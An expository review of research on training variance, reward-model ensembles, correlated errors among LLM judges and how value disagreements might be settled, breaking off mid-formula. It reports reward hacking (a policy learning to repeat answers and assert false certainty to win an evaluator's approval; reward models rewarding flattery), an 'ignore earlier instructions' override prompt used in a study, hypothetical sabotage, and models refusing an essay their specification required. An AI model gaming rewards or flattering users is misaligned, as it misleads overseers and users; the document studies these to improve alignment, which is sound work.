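A training process is path-dependent if details that should not matter, such as the order of the data, change the outcome. The forum post *Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning* argues that fine-tuning large language models is probably path-dependent. Copies of the small language model BERT fine-tuned with different seeds often generalise differently to new kinds of data, whereas copies of RoBERTa, a similar model with much longer pretraining, are more alike. Developers usually stop pretraining large models long before the models have learned all they can from the data, so the author expects them to behave like BERT. The author also notes that OpenAI researchers trained three to ten copies of a reward model and kept the best. The post, written in about two hours, includes no experiment on a large model.

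More recently, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found little sign of path dependence in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, a study of how fine-tuning on narrow bad examples can make a model behave badly in general. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice and varied the learning schedule, which sets how strongly the model changes at each point in training. If the path mattered a great deal, some schedules should have produced a model that learned the financial advice equally well but behaved better elsewhere. They found no strong case of this, and the apparent differences shrank as they used more test data. But they used only one dataset, and every run started from the same pretrained model.

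The order of the training stages, which developers control, had clear effects in the experiments by Liu and colleagues. Applying DPO before GRPO exaggerated the imbalance in the training data much less than the reverse order. Earlier training also limited what later training could change. A second round of SFT on roughly balanced data removed a Llama model's political preference however strong it had been, but DPO on balanced data left it almost unchanged. Some training sequences that included GRPO could not restore balance with any data mixture.

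Models with similar preferences can also differ in how easily a prompt overrides those preferences. Liu and colleagues added a prompt instruction telling the model to ignore earlier instructions and choose the other party's answer. Among Llama models that favoured Democratic answers after two training stages, this changed 39% of those answers in models that had been neutral after the first stage, and 14% in those that had already favoured them. A successor built by training its predecessor further could match the predecessor's scores on a test of values and still be easier to manipulate.

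Preferences can also pass from one model to another through unrelated data. Liu and colleagues trained small models on larger models' answers to mathematics, common-sense and general-knowledge questions. The larger models came in pairs that favoured opposite groups, and their agreement scores differed by 63 points on average. The small models trained on their answers differed in the same direction, by 1.5 to 5.6 points on average. If a developer trains a successor on its predecessor's answers, every run may inherit some of the same preferences, and comparing the runs would not reveal them.

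### Variation within a single model

Even a fully trained model can answer the same prompt differently each time, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured this variation by giving a fixed model the same task, usually at least 30 times, without retraining it. They split the model's error across those attempts into bias and variance, and call the share due to variance "error-incoherence".

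Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question wrongly in 10% of attempts, and each wrong answer counts as an error of 1. The squared bias is 0.1² = 0.01 and the variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so error-incoherence is 90%. If the model is wrong in 90% of attempts, the squared bias is 0.81 and the variance is still 0.09, so error-incoherence is 10%.

This bias is not the same as the shared error of a training recipe, because it includes whatever is peculiar to one training run. Suppose that half the runs of a recipe produce a model that mentions known obstacles in 95% of its reports, and the other half one that does so in 75%. On average, 15% of reports omit the obstacles. The expected squared error of 0.15 has three parts:

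- Shared error contributes 0.0225, the square of the average omission rate.
- Run-to-run variation contributes 0.01.
- Random variation within each model contributes 0.1175.

Averaging many answers from one model reduces only the last part, while averaging over many training runs also reduces the second.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety. Variance made up a larger share of the models' error when they reasoned longer or took more actions. This is partly because harder tasks take longer. But even among attempts at the same task, variance made up a larger share of the error in longer attempts, although these were about as accurate as shorter ones. Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different response nearly every time it was asked about being disconnected.

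The effect of model size depended on task difficulty. In the Qwen3 family, which goes up to 32 billion parameters, larger models made fewer errors on MMLU. Variance made up a smaller share of their error on easy questions, but on the hardest questions it fell more slowly than bias, so its share tended to grow, although this trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate, step by step, a procedure for minimising a mathematical function. In this artificial task, bias fell much faster than variance as network size increased.

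Hägele and colleagues tested ensembling by having o4-mini answer each of a set of graduate-level science questions 320 times and averaging the answers in groups of up to 32. As the theory predicts, the variance fell in inverse proportion to group size and the bias did not change.

Ensembling requires that the model can attempt the same task repeatedly from the same starting point. Once an agent has sent an email or deleted a file, any further attempt starts from a different situation. Mistakes can also accumulate, since each action builds on the last. Hägele and colleagues therefore consider ensembling impractical for agents that act in the world, though they expect other kinds of error correction to help. A developer can still compare several attempts where the starting point can be restored, such as on a copy of a program's code.

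The "Hot Mess" paper concludes that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are likely to resemble industrial accidents more than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. The forum post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that the paper blurs its technical definition of incoherence with the ordinary meaning of the word. This objection matters for questions about values because a model that sabotages one attempt in ten would have an error-incoherence of 90% in the calculation above, even if every act of sabotage followed a careful plan. The results also fit an explanation that has nothing to do with the models tested, according to *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*.

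Hägele and colleagues also chose tasks with well-defined targets, and they believe the training objectives for these tasks were not seriously wrong. They worry that if developers trained a model towards the wrong objective, the resulting bias would come to dominate as models improve. Their results therefore provide little evidence about a successor whose training rewards the wrong values.

### What three to five runs can show

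A standard deviation based on three runs is very imprecise. If results follow a bell curve, its 95% confidence interval extends from about half the measured value to more than six times it. With five runs, the interval is about 0.6 to 2.9 times the measured value. Liu and colleagues' figures are somewhat firmer because they combined eleven data mixtures, but the mixtures were not fully independent, since runs with the same seed shared their earlier training stages. Han declines to treat three runs as a stable estimate of variability.

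A few runs can still reveal a large difference between two recipes. Han's three style-trained models all scored higher than the three control models. If the recipe made no difference, one recipe's models would all outscore the other's 10% of the time by chance. This falls to 3% with four runs of each recipe and 0.8% with five.

Small samples are least useful for finding rare bad runs. If one run in ten produces a model with seriously worse values, a developer who does three runs will see no such model 73% of the time, and one who does five will see none 59% of the time. A developer would need 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

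The measured spread may also not apply to frontier systems. All four fine-tuning studies used LoRA, which saves compute by training a small number of added parameters instead of the whole network. They also started every run of a recipe from the same pretrained model, so they don't measure variation from pretraining. Frontier developers use far more reinforcement learning, which could add randomness, as GRPO did for two of the three models that Liu and colleagues tested. But larger models may converge more closely, as the Pythia models did. The small studies are good evidence that the seed can affect value-relevant behaviour while ordinary test scores stay the same, but they don't give a reliable estimate of how large the effect is in a frontier model. If the spread in frontier models is similar, a difference of a few percentage points between one predecessor and one successor could easily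 be due to chance.

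## Does averaging models of human preference protect against their errors?

Developers often train language models using a reward model, which predicts how much people would like an answer. The reward model serves as a proxy for human values, so its errors can end up in the finished system's behaviour. Researchers can train many small reward models with different random seeds, so reward models are the closest tested case of ensembling something that represents values.

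### How reward models learn and how training exploits them

The usual training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a note of which one a person preferred. The reward model gives each answer a score r. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% probability of being chosen. A response that leads by one point has a 73% probability, and one that leads by three points has a 95% probability. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

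A reward model's predictions depend only on the difference between two answers' scores, so adding ten points to the score of every answer to a prompt would not change them. The lowest or median score in an ensemble therefore means little if each model has its own zero point. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, solved this by adding a small penalty during training that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

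Developers use the scores in two main ways. In best-of-n selection, the language model writes n answers and the system returns the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning trains the language model to write answers that score higher, usually with a penalty for moving far from its original behaviour.

Both methods can lead to reward hacking. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) defines this as optimisation that pushes a model towards answers whose predicted reward is high but whose value to people is not correspondingly high. These answers are often repetitive, wordy or exaggerated in style. A reward model that is right about most ordinary answers can still overrate a few strange ones, and a search for the highest scores tends to find them.

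### An experiment with 25 reward models per task

Eisenstein and colleagues tested whether an ensemble would catch such errors. They pretrained five copies of T5, an early language model, at each of three sizes from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The pretraining seed changed the starting weights and the sample of text each copy was trained on. They then fine-tuned each copy with five more seeds, giving 25 reward models for each task and size.

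The three tasks were summarising Reddit posts, replying as a helpful assistant, and writing news summaries that are consistent with the article. For the news summaries, the reward models learned from examples labelled for factual consistency instead of from preference pairs.

The 25 models were almost equally accurate on familiar data. At the largest size, they averaged 71.4% on the Reddit task, 69.2% on the assistant task and 91.3% on the news task, with standard deviations between 0.5 and 0.8 percentage points.

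The preference models' scores diverged once the researchers optimised against one of the models. When one of the largest Reddit models picked the best of 64 summaries, it gave its choices an average score of 2.88, compared with 0.67 for a randomly chosen summary. Models with the same pretraining gave those choices 2.63, which removed about 11% of the apparent improvement. Models with different pretraining gave them 2.35, which removed 24%. Two models with the same pretraining picked the same summary 43% of the time, compared with 26% for two with different pretraining. Reinforcement learning made the scores diverge more, especially when the penalty for departing from the original model's behaviour was weak.

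The researchers then built ensembles of five and compared four ways to combine the scores. The mean weights all members equally, and the median ignores extreme scores. Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean penalises answers on which the members disagree, and the minimum uses only the lowest score. The table shows how often a larger T5 reward model scored the selected answer higher than one the language model produced without selection. The researchers selected each answer from 64 candidates on the Reddit task and 32 on the assistant task.

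| Combination rule | Reddit, same pretraining | Reddit, different pretraining | Assistant, same pretraining | Assistant, different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 87.3% | 90.0% | 80.5% | 81.6% |
| Median | 86.7% | 88.9% | 79.0% | 79.8% |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 87.2% | 89.5% | 78.8% | 79.7% |
| Minimum | 86.8% | 88.3% | 78.8% | 79.2% |
| Single reward model | 85.3% | 85.3% | 77.9% | 77.9% |

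The plain mean did best in every column, although the more cautious rules did slightly better with the smallest models on the Reddit task. Which models were in the ensemble mattered more than which rule combined them. On the Reddit task, taking the mean of five models that shared their pretraining improved on a single model by 2.0 points, while taking the mean of five with separate pretraining improved on it by 4.7. But separate pretraining is far more expensive, and few developers would pretrain a large model five times for this purpose.

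Ensembles also delayed reward hacking in reinforcement learning. When the researchers weakened the penalty to a quarter of its strength on the assistant task, using the smallest reward models, answer quality as scored by the larger reward model fell from 1.43 to −0.35 with a single reward model and from 1.50 to 0.04 with an ensemble that shared its pretraining. With a separately pretrained ensemble, it fell only from 1.51 to 1.22. On the Reddit task, however, even the separately pretrained ensemble of small models led to clearly worse summaries when the penalty was very weak.

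These scores probably overstate how well all the methods work, because the larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the models it was used to evaluate. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also used PaLM 2, a language model that had not been trained on those data, as a judge. Its ratings also favored ensembles, but they showed more reward hacking than the larger reward model's scores did.

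### Errors that every reward model made

The researchers also looked for changes in style that the ensembles had failed to prevent, and found five:

- On the assistant task, about half of the answers became lists, although lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the training data.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length.
- The longest stretch of text that Reddit summaries shared with the original post also doubled.
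- News summaries became much shorter.
- News summaries contained fewer numbers.

The last two changes are an easy way to avoid factual errors, because a summary that claims less is less likely to be wrong, but they also give the reader less information. Every member of the news ensemble rewarded these changes, so the average of their scores did too.

The preference data contained faint versions of some of these patterns. People preferred slightly longer Reddit summaries, for example, and optimisation turned that into a strong preference for length. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers in the training data, but underestimate it far from those data. Reinforcement learning moves the answers into this region, where all the reward models may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

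### What happens as the ensemble grows

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, proved what a policy (a language model trained on the scores) approaches as the number of reward models grows. They assume that training finds the best possible balance between a high reward and staying close to the original model. If the original model gives answer y with probability p(y), the trained policy then gives it with a probability proportional to

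p(y) · e^(r(y)/λ),

where λ (lambda) is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model.

Suppose a developer trains n reward models in independent runs of the same recipe, then optimizes a policy against their average score. If the models' errors cancel on average, the gap between this policy's true reward and the ideal policy's shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving the gap takes about four times as many reward models. If the runs share a bias, the policy converges just as fast, but to the one that is best under the biased reward.

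Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak essay. The model can give an honest answer, with a true value of 1, or a flattering one, with a true value of 0. Before training, it gives each answer half the time, and λ is 0.5. A policy trained on the true values would be honest 88% of the time. Now suppose all the reward models score the honest answer correctly, but half of them give the flattering answer 2 points and the other half give it −2. These errors cancel on average. In a second case, every reward model gives the flattering answer an extra 1.5 points. The table shows how often the trained policy would be honest, averaged over random draws of reward models.

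| Number of reward models averaged | Errors cancel | All models also overrate flattery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 48% |
| 4 | 77% | 36% |
| 100 | 87% | 28% |
| No limit | 88% | 27% |

In the second case, averaging makes the policy less honest. A single reward model sometimes errs far enough in the other direction that it happens to reward honesty, but averaging over a large ensemble cancels out these helpful errors. A developer who repeated the procedure with 100 reward models would get a similar policy each time, and each policy would flatter users more than the original model did.

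Stronger optimisation widens the difference. If λ falls to 0.25, the policy is honest 98% of the time with a very large unbiased ensemble and 12% of the time with the biased one. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that the damage depends on an exponential of the error divided by λ, so a small error in the reward can matter little when optimisation is weak and a great deal when it is strong.

The theorem describes a rate and is little help in choosing an ensemble's size. The constant in its worst-case bound grows exponentially as λ falls. In the unbiased example, the bound guarantees an average gap below five percentage points only with about seven billion reward models, although 100 are enough. The theorem also assumes optimal training. In experiments on safety and summarisation, Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that best-of-n selection came close to the optimum, but three common training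 methods, including DPO and GRPO, fell well short. They did not test ensembles.

### Merging weights instead of averaging scores

An ensemble of reward models has to score every answer several times. WARM needs less computation because it averages the weights of several reward models into a single network. *UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) instead creates the variety inside one model. It makes eight copies of parts of each layer, trains them on preference data so that seven can specialise, and then merges all eight into one set of weights.

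They compared the merged model with an ensemble of four reward models trained with different seeds, using TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters. Training the merged model took about two hours, compared with four for the ensemble and one for a single reward model. Once trained, it scored answers as fast as a single model, while the ensemble took four times as long.

GPT-4.1 nano judged answers from policies trained with the merged model to be about as good as those from policies trained with the ensemble's mean score. One version of the merged model won 22% of the comparisons and lost 18%, another won 12% and lost 17%, and the rest were ties. In separate tests, the merged models also reached higher scores during training than WARM, according to a larger reward model. But those scores still fell after peaking, which suggests that some reward hacking remained. The larger reward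 model was also trained on the same preference data, so it may have shared some of the errors.

Merging does not fix errors that all the copies share, as Fu and Xue acknowledge for both ensembles and weight averaging. It also rules out separate pretraining, the kind of variety that helped most in the T5 experiment. Networks pretrained separately usually organize what they have learned differently, so averaging their weights tends to produce a network that does not work. Eisenstein and colleagues note that the more efficient ensembles proposed by other researchers all varied only the fine-tuning.

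### How often different language models make the same mistakes

A developer could seek variety by building reward models on several companies' language models. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compares reward models built on Llama and Gemma, two families of open models, and finds that they differ systematically in the values they favour even when the preference data and training settings are identical. This fits the finding by Itzhak and colleagues that pretraining shapes cognitive biases, but it also complicates the case for averaging. If a Llama-based model favours one value and a Gemma-based model another, their average depends on how many of each the developer includes, and people's actual preferences may not lie between the two.

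On questions with known answers, models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. In a second set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed.

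*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend among 130 models. It compared only models from different developers, using a measure of similarity that corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. Faulty answer keys could explain some of the trend, because good models would be marked wrong on the same questions. But if the trend has continued, the strongest models of late 2026 share more mistakes than the models in these studies did.

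Similarity also affects how models judge each other. Goel and colleagues asked nine models to decide, without an answer key, whether other models' answers were correct. All nine favoured models similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, one large Qwen model accepted 71% of a much smaller Qwen model's answers and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% compared with 41%).

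Such correlation limits the benefit of adding members. If k models have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ (rho), averaging them reduces the variance of the error only as much as

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent models would. As k grows, this number approaches 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.2, no ensemble can be worth more than five independent models, however many members it has.

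Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for nine language models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the task closest to reward modelling, picking the better of two answers, the average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.44, so the nine votes were equivalent to about two independent ones. By the formula, ninety such judges would be equivalent to only 2.2. The majority vote was right 92.7% of the time, while the best single judge was right 95.5% of the time and a majority vote of equally accurate independent judges would have been right 99.5% of the time.

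Choosing judges from different companies did not remove the correlation between them. On a task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the three most strongly correlated pairs all came from different companies. Asking the judges to reason step by step increased the correlation. Kohli also tried methods that weight the judges by their accuracy or estimate their individual error patterns. The best stable method closed only 11% of the gap between the majority vote's actual accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent judges.

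In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) obtained a similar result when five judges selected the best of 32 answers to school mathematics problems. A small language model had written the answers, and most were wrong. Selecting by the judges' average score gave a correct answer for 10% of the problems, while a perfect judge would have found one for 37%. Ensembles of five beat single judges by 2.8 percentage points on average, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. No other combination rule clearly beat the plain mean, which agrees with the results for T5.

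A developer cannot work out how often all the models in a group fail together from the correlations between pairs of them. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) proves this and gives a ceiling for any system that passes on one model's answer. Its accuracy cannot exceed the share of questions that at least one model answers correctly. Suppose three models are each wrong on 20% of questions, and each pair is wrong together on 8%. All three may be wrong on the same 8%, or there may be no question that all three get wrong. A perfect method of choosing among their answers would reach 92% accuracy in the first case and 100% in the second. A developer needs the correct answers to the questions to find out which case applies.

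### Why the ensemble needs outside evidence

Afrin and Shihab prove that a similar limit applies to reward models' scores. If every judge overrates long answers by one point, the scores are exactly the same as they would be if the judges were accurate and long answers really were one point better. No analysis of the scores, or of the disagreement between judges, can distinguish these two cases. The developer needs an outside measure of quality, such as verified solutions or human ratings that did not go into the training data. A stronger language model can serve as this measure only to the extent that its errors are small or known.

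A small amount of outside evidence can make a large difference. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters to solve school mathematics problems. Its reward depended on how confidently an evaluator answered "yes" when asked whether the solution was correct. When the model was its own evaluator, its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. When training continued for much longer, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to repeat its final answer and to add unsupported claims that no other answer was logically possible.

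The researchers then averaged the judgements of four evaluators from different model families. The reward became smoother, but accuracy collapsed again because the model found phrases that got favourable judgements from most of the evaluators. In another version, they used a single evaluator but gave it the correct answers to some of the problems. Accuracy stayed stable with answers to 10% of the problems and declined only slightly with answers to 1%. In this experiment, a few known answers protected accuracy better than three additional evaluators. Mathematics problems have known answers, but it is harder to say what would count as one when reward models disagree about whether an assistant should be blunt or kind.

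## Can disagreement about values be settled by evidence?

Reconcile can correct a forecast of illness because the patient later falls ill or stays healthy. Two models that differ over whether an assistant should be blunt or kind are not forecasting any such event, so a developer would have to compare them with something else, such as human ratings, a written specification, the predecessor's own judgements, or the later consequences of an action. The standard the developer picks would determine what agreement between the models means and whose errors or choices it carries over.

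### Human ratings

Suppose one model estimates that 60% of people would find certain comments hateful, another estimates 20%, and in a survey 30% do. With a small enough margin, Reconcile would move both estimates to about 30%. The models would then agree about a fact, but this would not settle whether a website should delete comments that 30% of people find hateful. That depends on whom the developer asks and how many objections are enough.

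Developers often decide this before training, by giving each comment the label that most of its raters chose. As with votes among models, a larger panel gives a more stable answer by removing the minority's view. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) describes a different drawback of small panels, which is that two similar comments may go to different raters and get opposite labels. If 30% of people find each comment hateful, this would happen 34% of the time with panels of three. The model then learns from inconsistent labels even if every rater is consistent.

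Raters often disagree for reasons that more careful rating would not remove. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues cite a study in which feminist and anti-racist activists labelled hate speech systematically differently from crowd workers. They therefore trained a model to predict each rater's label separately, using 27,665 posts from the social network Gab that 18 people had rated for hate speech. A vote among the predicted ratings matched the actual majority slightly better than a model trained on majority labels. On six tasks about emotions, neither approach was clearly better. More usefully, the model could often predict where people would disagree. The variance of its predicted ratings, which cannot exceed 0.25, averaged 0.170 when it got the majority label wrong and 0.049 when it got it right. A developer could therefore use the variance to decide when the model should abstain.

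*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) makes the choice of raters explicit. The developer specifies a jury, such as six men and six women, and the system predicts how individual raters with those characteristics would judge a new comment. It repeats this with many randomly drawn juries and reports the median result. It can also find the smallest change in the jury's composition that would reverse the decision. When 18 online community moderators composed juries for toxic comments, the juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members as a large existing dataset implied, and 14% of the classifications changed. Evidence about raters can show what each jury would decide, but not whether the moderators' juries were better than the dataset's.

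Modelling raters separately does not always help the minority. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) tested this approach on posts near the boundary between hateful and merely offensive, where it widened the gap in agreement.

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested how the way disagreement between raters is handled affects the language model trained on their ratings. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a model's answers to prompts related to gender. Raters differed on 85% of the answers, counting even a one-point difference on a five-point scale. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did, but people within each group also disagreed a great deal. The researchers then trained seven models on the toxicity ratings. Training on all the individual ratings reduced toxicity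 by 53% more than training on majority labels.

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement is a useful signal, but training on the average rating worked almost as well as keeping every rating. Much of the benefit may therefore come from recording how strongly people felt, which a majority label discards. GPT-4o-mini scored the toxicity of all the trained models, so the experiment shows which labels produce a less toxic model by one standard, but not which method represents minorities best.

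Some researchers want models to reproduce the spread of human opinion. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) describes training a model so that its answers to a question follow the distribution of people's answers. This would preserve the minority's view but not make individual answers stable. If people split 70–30 and both a predecessor and its successor match that split, their independently sampled answers will differ 42% of the time. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) warns that a model can cover every view across the population and still tell each user what they already believe.

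Others doubt that people's actual preferences should be the standard. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) argues that a set of non-negotiable objectives should come first, even though this rules out many preferences people have. Somebody would then have to write these objectives down.

### A written specification

Some developers publish a specification, a document that describes how their models should behave. If a developer used it to settle disagreements between two models, agreement would mean that both models comply with the document as the same judge reads it. The result would reflect the drafters' choices and any gaps or contradictions in the text.

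Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for such flaws in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, a study from Anthropic's fellows programme. They generated the test cases as follows:

1. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations.
2. For each pair, one of three language models wrote a user request that forced a trade-off between the two values.
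3. For each request, they added versions in which the user already leans towards one of the values.
4. They removed refusals and incomplete requests, which left more than 410,000, and identified about 300,000 that were sufficiently different from one another.

One request was about whether an internet company that serves both wealthy cities and poor rural areas should charge its poorer customers less. Claude Opus 4 argued strongly for the lower price, while GPT-4.1 stressed profitability.

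Twelve models answered the requests: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. For each request, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible answers from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it) for each of two values, then placed the models' answers on it. The disagreement score is the larger of the two standard deviations, one for each value. A score of 1.5 or more means that at least two models are three or more points apart. If eleven models get the same result, the twelfth has to be six points away to reach 1.5, so a high score usually reflects more than a single outlier. At least two models differed significantly on more than 220,000 requests, and most of the models diverged on more than 70,000.

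Averaging would have hidden these splits. If six models score 5 for fairness and six score 1, the average is 3, the same as if all twelve had given a neutral answer.

To test whether disagreement points to flaws in a specification, Zhang and colleagues checked the answers of the five OpenAI models against the April 2025 version of OpenAI's specification. Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged each answer, which passed if at least two of them rated it compliant. The table shows the results for three samples of 1,000 requests each.

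| | Random requests | High disagreement among all twelve models | High disagreement among the OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five answers pass | 76.1% | 39.3% | 17.9% |
| Some pass and some fail | 22.8% | 57.1% | 77.0% |
| All five answers fail | 1.1% | 3.6% | 5.1% |

Zhang and colleagues treat requests on which all five models fail as a sign of a problem in the specification, because five very different answers should normally include an acceptable one. Such failures were 4.6 times as common where the OpenAI models disagreed strongly as in the random sample. Among requests on which the OpenAI models disagreed, the rate rose from 0.7% at the lowest levels of disagreement to 9.7% at the highest. The researchers read some of these cases and found contradictions in the specification. For example, under the specification, models should assume that users have good intentions, but should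 also restrict risky information. Answering a borderline question may therefore break the second rule, while refusing may break the first.

Disagreement is therefore a good way to find requests that the drafters should look at, but it is weak evidence that any one request exposes a contradiction. On 77% of the requests that divided the OpenAI models, the judges passed some answers and failed others, so their reading of the specification already favoured some answers. Better training on the existing text might settle many of these disagreements. On another 17.9%, very different answers all passed, which suggests that the text leaves the choice open.

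The judges also disagreed with each other, with a chance-corrected agreement of only 0.42, where 1 is perfect. When one user wanted a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, o3 accepted an answer that left them out because it contained no falsehoods, while Claude 4 Sonnet considered the omission itself inaccurate. At the highest levels of disagreement, all five models fail on 9.7% of requests if the judges decide by majority vote, and on 49.4% if one judge's objection is enough. The majority vote discards the judges' disagreement, even though the study's main finding is that disagreement is informative.

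Models can also agree on an answer that conflicts with the specification. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the specification required them to present views from across the spectrum of opinion. Comparing the models with each other would not have revealed this conflict, as with other shared errors. If the models were right and the specification was wrong, as readers may think, correcting the models to match it would make them worse.

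Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their list of values and most of their scoring came from Claude models, which may have biased the results. They also cannot rule out that differences in training data caused much of the disagreement.

Principles also conflict on requests that weren't designed to make them conflict. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) took pairs of answers from two widely used preference datasets and had GPT-4o judge which answer was favoured by each of 21 principles, such as respecting human rights and being helpful. The principles conflicted on 15–20% of the pairs. Even when all the principles that favoured an answer favoured the same one, human raters preferred the other answer overall 14% of the time in one dataset and 29% in the second. GPT-4o may have misjudged some of these cases. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) interprets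 them as raters misreading or ignoring the principles, and concludes that written principles can differ significantly from the ones people enforce.

### The predecessor's judgements

A developer could ask the predecessor which of two answers is better and correct the successor wherever the two models disagree. Agreement would then mean that the successor imitates its predecessor, including its mistakes. If the successor's judgement had improved, the developer would be correcting the improvement as if it were an error.

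Buyl and colleagues' results show that using a model as its own standard can be misleading. When choosing between two answers, GPT-4o went against its own unanimous judgements about the principles less than 1% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went against those same GPT-4o judgements 7–9% of the time, and DeepSeek-V3 8–16%. The comparison is weak evidence about which model applies the principles best, because GPT-4o supplied the standard.

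The successor may also fail to learn the predecessor's priorities. Buyl and colleagues ranked the principles by how often each prevailed in a conflict. Reward models trained on the human preferences ordered 14–21% of the pairs of principles differently from the human raters. But the small language models trained with these reward models ordered 44–71% of the pairs differently, and were no closer to the raters than before training. The small models may have been bad at comparing answers, since on one dataset one of them chose against the principles about two-thirds of the time when the principles all favored the same answer, which is worse than guessing.

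A more basic problem is that the predecessor may not have a settled judgement. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B on 2,939 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The models could blame the narrator, the other party, both or neither, or give no verdict. The study measured how often the verdict changed when the story was reworded or the question was put in a different format.

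| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| None (the same question again) | 8.3% |
| Trivial edits, such as an added remark about the weather | 7.5% |
| A sentence meant to sway the verdict | 10.8% |
| A different point of view, such as third-person narration | 24.3% |
| Explanation before the verdict instead of after it | 22.8% |
| Same instructions, moved to the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) | 22.5% |
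| No instructions, only the story | 55.0% |

Trivial edits had no more effect than asking again, but the point of view and the format mattered a great deal. Without instructions, the share of verdicts that blamed only the narrator fell from 38% to 9%. That comparison is less reliable because another model had to infer a verdict from free-form advice, and even human annotators agreed only moderately on how to classify the advice. Models that reason at length before answering were not much more consistent, and 19.4% of their verdicts changed. The researchers also note that a different point of view can subtly change what a reader infers about people's intentions, so some of those changes may be reasonable.

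Two different models disagreed on 29% of the original stories on average, about as often as a single model changed its verdict when the story switched to the third person (27%). A disagreement between a predecessor and its successor on one version of a question is therefore weak evidence that their values differ. If each model blames the narrator in half of all reasonable versions of a story, and the developer separately picks a random version for each, the models will disagree half the time despite having the same overall tendency. If one model blames the narrator in 90% of versions and the other in 10%, the difference is much more likely to reflect their values.

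The developer could use only those verdicts of the predecessor that stay the same across many versions. Rewording the story changed only 9% of the verdicts that blamed the other party, but 54% of the verdicts that nobody was at fault. Keeping only the stable verdicts would therefore exclude many of the morally ambiguous cases, where a standard would be most useful.

### Later consequences and the part that evidence can settle

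Consequences are the closest substitute for the outcomes that Reconcile needs. If two models recommend different treatments, doctors can observe which patients recover. Agreement would then mean that the models make the same predictions about recovery. This agreement would still reflect the choice of what to measure and for how long, since a treatment that saves lives may also cause pain or cost more. The developer also normally observes only the consequences of the action taken, and needs an experiment to learn what the alternative would have done.

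There is a good argument that such evidence could settle many disputes that seem to be about values. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) describe a person who wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly and has to choose between two short paths. One path leads to the left edge of a grid. Someone who believes the robot will reappear on the right, near the treasure, prefers this path, while someone who believes the edge is a dead end prefers the other. Both have the same goal, but an observer who ignored their beliefs would conclude that one likes the left edge.

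Marklund and Van Roy therefore give each path the score

rewards along the path + V(final position),

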